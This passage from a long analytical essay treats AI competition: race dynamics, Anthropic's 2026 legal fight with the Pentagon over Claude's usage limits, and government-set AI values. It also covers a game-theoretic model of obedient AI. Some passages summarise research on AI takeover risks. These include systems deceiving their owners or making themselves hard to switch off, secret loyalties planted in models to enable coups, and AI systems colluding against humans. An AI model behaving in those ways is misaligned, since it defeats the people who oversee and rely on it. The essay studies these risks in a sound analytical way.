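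The race model gives a rough idea of what the example would have to achieve. If µ = 1, e = 1 and no team knows its position, four teams each choose a safety level of 1/4, and the risk of disaster is 75%. A fifth team lowers safety to 1/5 and raises the risk to 80%. To offset this, the newcomer must make precautions a fifth less burdensome for every team, lowering k from 1 to 0.8. A larger reduction would make the race safer than it was with four teams. However, the model leaves out Mowshowitz's main worry, that a strong competitor may make everyone else go faster. It also assumes that without the newcomer there would be only four teams, when its founders might have strengthened one of the others or started a different company.

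### Have rivals copied good practices?

Amodei's account of his recruits is hard to check, because he refers to the practice only as "X" and doesn't name the companies. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits.

The clearest case of copying came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Alberto recounts that Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same. Given the timing, OpenAI was almost certainly responding to Anthropic. But its promise followed months of break-ins by AI agents, so public alarm may have influenced OpenAI more than competition for staff did.

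The copied practice also fell short of what was promised. Mowshowitz wrote in December that neither company had given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both had intellectual property to protect. Competition may have helped spread the practice, but the need to keep secrets from competitors also limited it.

It is less clear whether rivals copied Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* serves a similar purpose, but both companies were worried about the same dangers, so they could have arrived at similar rules independently.

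Anthropic has also weakened its standards because of its rivals. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause. According to Frontier Voices, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If rivals had copied the pledge, Anthropic would have had less reason to drop it.

Delays seem to spread less easily among developers than documents or inspections do. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then started one by releasing ChatGPT. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not start training its next major model until January at the earliest, at least six weeks behind schedule. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026),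 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement a few hours later. It proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, which is different from postponing a model. Whether other developers postpone their own training runs will be a better test of whether delays spread.

Amodei does not expect a good example alone to be enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his view that safety rules should be compulsory, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. A doctor who wants honest advice needs only one good assistant, but protecting people from a catastrophe requires every frontier developer to be careful, including those whose products they would never choose.

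## How rivalry between states affects whose instructions AI follows

Competition among AI suppliers helps governments that buy AI, because an army that dislikes one company's terms can go to another. A government can also punish a supplier that refuses its terms, by using procurement law against it or scaring off its other customers. It has more reason to do this when it fears a foreign rival.

An army whose AI supplier forbids certain uses will accept those limits if changing supplier would be worse. Rivalry between states makes the limits harder to accept, because the army may fear that an enemy's AI has none, but this alone may not be enough to make it leave. The army is more likely to leave if suppliers are also competing and a second company offers an almost equally good system without limits.

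### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 Anthropic came under this kind of pressure from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in August in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see how the military used Claude.

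In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. In a January 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. In it he also described military AI as a race and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment.

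Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and so might fail the commanders who used it, which is a worry about direct alignment. Anthropic's main argument for the surveillance limit was that AI allows new kinds of monitoring that existing laws do not address. This is mostly a worry about social alignment, because the Americans under surveillance would not be the ones operating Claude.

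On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because Claude would have to be a danger to the military to justify the first and indispensable to it to justify the second.

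Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The original agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The talks were still not over on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, when his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close".

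### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes, and the parts of the agreement it published rely largely on limits the government had already set for itself. For instance, OpenAI's models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where law or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Axios had reported a few days earlier that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems.

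In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he had an obvious reason to disparage a competitor. OpenAI said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety systems, which might give it more power to enforce its terms than Anthropic had. But Anthropic's terms were stricter, because its limits would have applied even to uses that the law allowed.

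If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use a weaker model. One company insisting alone could not force that choice, and it left the business to its rivals. Staff at OpenAI and Google disagreed with their companies to some extent, and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military technology during the US war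 with Iran.

The final rulings also went different ways, partly because Congress had worded the two laws differently. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares them:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might cause the harm** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What they might do to a system** | sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
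| **Ruling on Anthropic** | Lin, 27 August: designation unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September: designation lawful |

Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

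The D.C. Circuit split two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* notes that Trump nominated both judges in the majority and President George H. W. Bush nominated Henderson. Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to count as manipulation.

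The majority said they did not dispute Lin's reading of the other law. But the two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

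The D.C. Circuit and Lin also read some of the evidence differently. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter a model already running on military systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions. Lin had noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it.

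On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). It was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can use Claude.

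### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that voters elected the president, not Amodei. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new military technology is up to the President and the Secretary of War. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier of mission-critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, commanders would have had to negotiate with a supplier during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the limits.

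Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions. It argues that it knows better than its customers where its models fail, and that it may refuse to sell them for purposes it considers unsafe. Thayer concedes that a company may refuse to sell, and Lin held that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. The two sides are therefore closer on principle than the insults of February suggest. They disagree mainly about whether the government can both end the contract and exclude the company from work done by government contractors.

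They also disagree about what should happen where the law sets no rule. A system that obeys every lawful order protects outsiders only as well as the law does. Congress could forbid the use of AI for mass surveillance, which would settle the matter with more legitimacy than a company's terms of service. Until it does, the decision falls to either the supplier or the department, which also operates the system.

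The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could affect alignment work well beyond this case. All frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation whatever its purpose, the government could try to exclude any of these developers. It would still have to show that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to remove refusals from the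 models it offers, including refusals that protect people other than the user.

It is less clear how far rivalry between states caused the dispute. Hegseth's memorandum ties the "any lawful use" clause to a military race, and the Iran war made the D.C. Circuit more willing to defer to him. But in Lin's account, the government wanted to punish a critic, and Trump's announcement attacked Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company". Even a state without foreign enemies would prefer tools that obey it. The case is strong evidence that a government can put heavy pressure on a developer over whose instructions its AI follows, but only moderate evidence that it does so out of fear of a rival.

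A developer whose model is hard to replace can resist this pressure for longer. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and in the spring several agencies discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence. In November Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk, complaining that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Both categories are much broader than the limit recorded in court, which covered lethal autonomous warfare.

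### Google's pledge on weapons

In February 2025 Google voluntarily removed from its AI principles its promises not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made these promises in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. The new principles still refer to international law and human rights, but no longer list uses that Google will not pursue.

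Google cited rivalry between states as its reason, but it also had commercial reasons. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. By refusing military work, Google would have given up business that its competitors were free to take. Concern for democracy and concern for market share both favoured the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

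A pledge like Google's is also easier to drop than a contract term. Google didn't need anyone's consent to remove it, and the people it protected, potential targets of weapons or surveillance, had no right to enforce it.

### Values set by governments

States also make rules about what AI systems may say. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Providers must also prevent content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity.

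Technical guidance from 2024 turns these phrases into tests. Companies should keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 safety risks. A model should refuse at least 95% of questions sampled from a set it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those sampled from a set it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so to pass, a chatbot has to give acceptable answers on politics rather than refuse to discuss it.

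A chatbot that won't discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 is following its provider's instructions, and through them the state's, and it fails a user who wants to know what happened. The Chinese government would probably want this control even without a foreign rival, but competition seems to have loosened its rules on generative AI somewhat. The first draft, in April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard that no language model meets. The final version asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted systems not offered to the public in mainland China. Regulators probably made these changes partly so that Chinese companies would not fall behind, but they kept the political requirements.

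The United States has used its power as a customer. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking:** The model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** Developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

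One of the order's examples is an AI image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American founders. A supplier can show that it complies by disclosing its instructions to the model or its test results, and it doesn't have to hand over the model itself. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke the principles, the supplier may have to pay for removing the system.

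The Chinese rules cover almost every chatbot open to the public in mainland China, while the American order covers only federal purchases. An American company can sell a model with any political slant to other customers, and it can challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did. The difference could shrink in practice because training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a developer might give all its users the version the government prefers.

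Unlike the Chinese rules, which are openly political, the American order demands neutrality, yet it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. For federal contracts, the government decides which answers are neutral, so a later administration could keep the same two principles and apply them to quite different opinions.

Rivalry has made the values of AI systems a matter of foreign policy as well. In its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, published on the day of the order, the White House told officials to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. That September, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Users in other countries may want neither government's views. Comparing Chinese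 and American models helps them only if the two sets are biased in different directions on the question they care about.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of AI altogether, in which case it would not matter who had been ahead.

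Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could lead to war. States under pressure might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating a launch decision, is a precedent. A rival's AI is harder to measure than its planes and missiles, so each side could overrate its chances and fight. One side might also fear that the other was about to find its submarines or build a perfect missile shield. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence at such tasks, but leaders who believed in the threat might still be quick to attack in a crisis. AI could also make peace easier, for example by helping inspectors monitor arms control agreements.

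Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages fear of other countries and makes careful discussion of safety look like a luxury. It can also persuade a government to speed up because it believes that others have, and the others may then respond. The missile gap that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe is an example of acting on such a mistaken belief. The United States rushed to build missiles to catch up with a Soviet arsenal that barely existed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended describing AI as a shared project for the common good.

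Both papers oppose a race, but they give somewhat conflicting advice about how to discuss one. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the claim that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the world. Anyone who believes this has a strong motive to race, so repeating the claim may do the harm that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. The warning about losing control weakens that motive, because a superintelligence that the winner cannot control is hardly worth having. But a government may believe the claim about dominance and ignore the warning. Still, an author who avoids both topics leaves the discussion to people who want a race.

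Talk of an AI race is common in the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Showing that such talk makes anyone speed up is harder, because a real race would also make people talk about racing, and companies that want subsidies or lighter regulation have a reason to talk about it either way. Internal documents in which officials justify a decision by citing a rival's progress would be better evidence. Hegseth's memorandum comes close, but it shows how he justified the policy, not what he would have done without a rival.

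### Whether the United States and China are in the same race

The United States and China clearly compete over AI. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and China promised in 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But countries can compete over AI in factories, weapons or world markets without both trying to build a superintelligence first. Only a race to superintelligence closely resembles the winner-takes-all models.

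China's official plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan for putting AI into industry, science, healthcare and government. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar tools in key areas by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets without having the most capable model. The plan fits Rendall and colleagues' view of China's intentions. Chinese companies have also published many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be surprising if the government believed that a small lead in AI could let one country dominate the world.

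Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described artificial general intelligence as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim. These statements could be marketing, but they could also be an early sign of a national policy, since American companies had been saying similar things for years before their government took much interest.

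China's restraint may not be a choice. A country short of advanced chips cannot win a contest of computing power, so it has good reason to concentrate on applications and give models away. China might behave differently if it obtained more chips, so its present behaviour is limited evidence of what it wants. It could also have a secret programme, though the largest training runs need data centres and power supplies that are hard to hide.

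On the public evidence, the US government talks about winning, while China's talks about adoption. Several American companies are trying to build superintelligence, and a few Chinese companies have similar aims. This doesn't establish that the two states are in the same race, which weakens the argument that an American developer must cut its precautions or see China win. There is still a danger that American efforts to win could push China into such a race, because in Stafford and colleagues' model, a capable state that is behind takes its greatest risks when it faces a very hostile rival. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, which might help each understand the other's aims.

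## What happens when every AI system serves its owner faithfully

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whose instructions an AI system should follow. If engineers perfected direct alignment, every system would do exactly what its owner wanted. No agent would break into another company unless its owner told it to. But the owners would still compete, with much better tools.

### Twenty-one obedient systems

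In a hypothetical industry of 21 firms, each firm can run an AI system that earns its owner 10 and costs each of the other 20 firms 1, perhaps by sending so many automated enquiries that rivals have to pay to sort through them.

If all 21 firms run their systems, each gains 10 from its own and loses 20 from the others', so it ends at −10. If none did, each would be at 0. But a firm that switches off alone drops to −20, because the other 20 systems still harm it. Running the system makes a firm 10 better off whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with 21 players, and it arises even though every system works correctly.

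The trap is hard to see at first. The first firm to adopt the system gains 10, and when ten firms have it, each is still ahead by 1. The adopters start to lose money only when a twelfth firm joins, and by then none of them can afford to stop alone.

Faithful agents could also help their owners escape this outcome by negotiating a contract that takes effect only if all 21 firms sign, so that no firm can gain by refusing. A smaller agreement might work too. If 12 firms switch off, each ends at −9, slightly better than the −10 it gets when all 21 carry on, while the other nine make 2 each. Every member would rather be one of the nine, but if the contract lapses when membership falls below 12, a member that leaves goes back to −10.

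The firms would still need a way to verify compliance and a penalty of more than 10 for cheating, because a faithful agent breaks a contract when its owner tells it to. AI might make verification easier, since a firm could let an inspector read its system's instructions, while a manager's intentions are harder to inspect. Firms with secrets to protect may not agree to such inspections.

Law can achieve the same result without a contract. If each victim could claim back its loss of 1, an owner would pay 20 to earn 10, and so would switch the system off. Competing firms already face laws against fraud, pollution and sabotage. Few people will sue over small losses spread across many victims, so a regulator may have to act instead.

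Society also includes people outside the 21 firms. If the systems hurt rivals by offering customers lower prices, customers might gain 300 in total while the firms lose 210, leaving society 90 better off. An agreement among the firms to switch off their systems would then be a cartel. Agents that are good at negotiating truces would probably be good at fixing prices too.

### Measuring misalignment in a population

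In this example, each system is aligned with one firm and misaligned with 20. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, offer a way to put a number on such situations. They define misalignment for a whole population of people and AI systems, as the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals. If each member has one goal and all the goals exclude one another, the formula is

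M = Σ 2nᵢnⱼ / (n(n − 1))

- n is the number of people and AI systems in the population.
- nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers that hold goal i and goal j.
- The sum covers every pair of different goals once.

For example, suppose in a population of ten, five members hold one goal, three hold another and two hold a third. The sum is 2 × (15 + 10 + 6) = 62, and n(n − 1) is 90, so M is about 0.69. A score of 0 means no goals conflict. In a large population divided evenly among k goals, M approaches (k − 1)/k.

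Suppose the 21 firms have mutually exclusive goals and each firm's system shares its owner's goal. The formula then covers 42 members with 21 goals, and M is 1,680/1,722, or 0.976. If each system instead ignored its owner and pursued an incompatible goal of its own, M would be 1. Perfect direct alignment therefore lowers M by only 0.024, because it removes the conflict between each firm and its own system but none of the conflict between firms.

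Treating the firms' goals as mutually exclusive overstates the conflict, since two competitors can both make money. The general version of the measure gives each pair of goals a probability of conflict between 0 and 1. If that probability were 0.1 for every pair of rivals, the score would be 0.098. The score depends heavily on these probabilities, which somebody has to choose.

The measure also scores each area of life separately. If the firms compete for profit but agree completely on avoiding a catastrophe, they score 0.976 on profit and 0 on catastrophe, an average of 0.488. Kierans and colleagues can also give less weight to areas that people care less about. This makes the score useful for finding where agreement is possible.

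An AI system may even be aligned with its owner's opponents. In an earlier version of the paper, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) suggest that Russian propagandists may have considered themselves well aligned with Facebook's AI, because it helped to spread their material. The company's shareholders could also have been content with it, because it made money.

### Do ruthless owners win?

The firms in the example all behave alike, but in practice some owners are more ruthless than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour the ruthless ones. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as the members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different purposes, base new versions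 on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught breaking the law. The second system can do everything the first can, and it can also commit profitable crimes that are unlikely to be discovered. It may seldom do so, but when it does, its owner gains an advantage. Competitors then have to copy that owner or lose business.

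Much of Hendrycks's paper concerns AI systems that come to serve themselves, for instance by deceiving their owners or making themselves hard to switch off. This cannot happen if we assume perfect direct alignment. The argument about the law still holds, because in that case the owner chose the weaker rule.

How fast this would happen depends on the number of rounds of selection. Suppose ruthless firms have 10% of an industry's business and grow by 10% each round, while scrupulous firms grow by 5%. The ruthless firms need about 47 rounds to reach half of the industry. If a round takes a year, legislators have decades to respond. Hendrycks answers that generations matter rather than years, and that AI generations could be very short. With one round a month, 47 rounds take less than four years. That answer is stronger for software than for the companies that own it, because a company can replace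 its AI system overnight, but customers, factories and contracts move between companies more slowly. Ruthless behavior would probably spread fastest if scrupulous firms copied the instructions that ruthless firms give their AI systems.

Selection favours whatever is profitable, and that depends heavily on the law. If fines cost the ruthless firms an average of 6% of their business each round, their growth falls to 4% and the scrupulous firms gain on them. The outcome then depends on whether regulators detect violations. Hendrycks describes how Volkswagen installed software that made its cars run cleaner during official emissions tests than on the road. A faithful AI system could help a company design such software, but it could also help a regulator discover it.

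Selection also needs variation. If every firm had to use models that refuse to help with crimes, there would be little variation, but firms can retrain downloadable models. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop selection. He suggests that AI systems with different goals could band together against any system that exploits the others, an arrangement he calls a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It would work only while no single member was stronger than all the rest combined, and its members might collude against humans.

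### When institutions stop needing people

Today even ruthless firms need workers and customers, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove this limit even if every system obeys its owner. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because ordinary people earn wages to spend. Governments likewise need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even dictators have a reason to keep some public support.

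People also influence institutions deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without that dependence.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make companies and governments less dependent on people. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that lets faster and cheaper AI systems decide, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. As wages shrink as a share of the economy, consumers would have less influence over what it produces. Governments would begin to draw most of their revenue from AI businesses, and with automated police and soldiers, fewer people could refuse a government's orders. Every system may have done what its owner asked at each step, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning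 individual systems is not enough to prevent this outcome.

In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but control less and less of what happens. In the worse outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Rising wages in the early years would not disprove the theory. In a simplified model in the paper, inspired by simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

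The best existing comparison is with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil and similar sources instead of their citizens' taxes and can therefore ignore their citizens more. The comparison only partly supports the argument, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians as teachers, officials and soldiers. Pensioners are another partial counterexample. Most no longer work, but governments support them because they vote and because today's workers expect to retire. Nobody knows how long such support would last in a country where hardly anyone worked.

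Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would only move the problem, because people would then depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on them. Owning shares in AI companies might leave people less exposed, but the paper cites Beren Millidge's warning that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those landowners remained wealthy for generations, however, which is a much milder fate than the worst outcome the paper describes.

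Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates, which would represent people faithfully and keep up with fast-moving institutions. A delegate could read a 2,000-page bill overnight and explain how it would affect its owner. But even a skilled delegate can negotiate little for an owner who has nothing the other side needs. Delegates would therefore be most useful while people still have votes and jobs to bargain with, and could use that time to secure lasting rights for them. Limits on AI in government and business could also help, but a country that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals.

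*Gradual Disempowerment* is a conceptual argument. It proposes measurements, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but reports none. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. But a collapse in wages could interrupt that progress, because companies that sell to households would lose money too, and voters might elect a government that restricted AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That would make a successful backlash harder but not impossible, particularly if it came early.

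### What people would ask for

Suppose people keep their wealth and their votes. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argues that obedient AI would then mostly serve private consumption. He thinks aligning AI with people would have roughly the same effect as making them much richer, and people spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, gifts and charity made up 3.1% of the median American household's spending.

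Barnett doubts that many customers would buy AI that works for the good of everyone. Employers want workers who serve them, and a worker devoted to all of humanity would have trouble getting hired. Competition between developers therefore favours direct alignment over social alignment. Collina and colleagues describe how opposite biases cancel out, but this does not help here because it serves the user's own goal.

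Private consumption is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when it hurts somebody who can neither pay nor vote. Barnett's example is meat, which most people keep eating even though many of them dislike causing animals to suffer. He worries that AI systems might one day be able to suffer, and that their suffering might make them more productive. This worry is speculative, but the same reasoning applies to future generations and to poor people in other countries.

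The 3.1% figure probably understates people's generosity, because it leaves out volunteering and the taxes they vote to pay. Barnett acknowledges that it is not a full measure. Another reply is that once people are rich enough, they will run out of selfish things to buy, so most of their wealth will go to moral causes. Barnett points out that we are much richer than our ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share. Still, even a constant share could do a lot of good. If households became ten times richer and still gave 3.1%, their gifts would equal 31% of what they spend today.

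Barnett is less worried than Hendrycks about competition itself. He argues that past competition probably increased total consumption by encouraging innovation, and he thinks it unlikely that future competitors will waste nearly everything they have. Competition among the 21 firms destroys more than it creates for the people competing, but Barnett's account of history suggests that such cases have been the exception. His own argument hardly depends on competition, since a monopolist's customers would be just as selfish.

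### If one side wins

If one company bought all 21 firms, they would stop harming one another, but the new owner would have no reason to avoid harming anyone else. Each system earns 10 and costs the group 20, so the owner would switch them all off, raising the total from −210 to 0. But if each system instead cost the public 20, the owner would run all 21, just as the competing firms did, and the public would lose 420.

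A winner could also use obedient AI to take political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed helpers, who could refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove the need for their cooperation.

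Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could be used to seize power. A head of state could have military and government systems built to obey only him. Insiders at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, and an army using those models would believe its systems were loyal until they turned on it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup and carry out cyberattacks. Only the secret loyalty involves a failure of direct alignment, because the army does not get what it wanted. In the other two cases, the systems could be perfectly faithful.

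No such coup has taken place, so the paper analyzes possible routes to one and is not evidence of how likely they are. Its remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties, and ensuring that no small group has sole access to the most powerful systems. A system that refuses an illegal order is deliberately less faithful to whoever gives it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic could discourage suppliers from building in such refusals.

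Low conflict on the population measure, M, can be misleading. If a ruler has 10,000 AI systems that share his goal, and 100 citizens all want something incompatible with it, M is about 0.02, which indicates nearly perfect alignment. The competing firms score 0.976. The formula counts every member equally, so the ruler can lower the score by adding obedient AI systems. It also doesn't account for the citizens' powerlessness.

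Anyone who prefers one winner to many competitors has to show that rules could not prevent the same harms while leaving several developers in business. They also have to show that somebody could overrule or replace the winner, however good its intentions. Hendrycks tells an optimistic story in which one company dominates AI and all goes well. The story requires all of the company's researchers to be trustworthy and to resist the corrupting effect of power, and he considers it highly improbable.

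Those who prefer competition have to show that competitors can be made to respect people outside the contest, and that those people will keep something the competitors need. They also need a reason to think competition will last, because a race for a decisive prize could end with a single winner, who might have succeeded by taking the fewest precautions.

Both sides probably need a public authority that can restrain the most powerful developer. An authority strong enough to make 21 firms keep a contract might also be strong enough to seize their systems, so both must also explain who would restrain the authority.

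## Whether shared goals can hold AI rivals back

Rival developers may not need a powerful authority to restrain them if they all fear the same disaster. On 12 September 2026 the leaders of four competing AI companies agreed within nine hours that development should slow down, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Even if they were sincere, they may have changed little, because a developer's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do as well as on what it wants.

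### When everyone would rather be careful

The prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B turns into an assurance game if the payoff for rushing alone falls from 5 to 3. A shared fear that a rushed system would badly damage its own developer could cause that drop. The fear would probably lower the payoff for mutual rushing too, but this example keeps it at 2 for simplicity.

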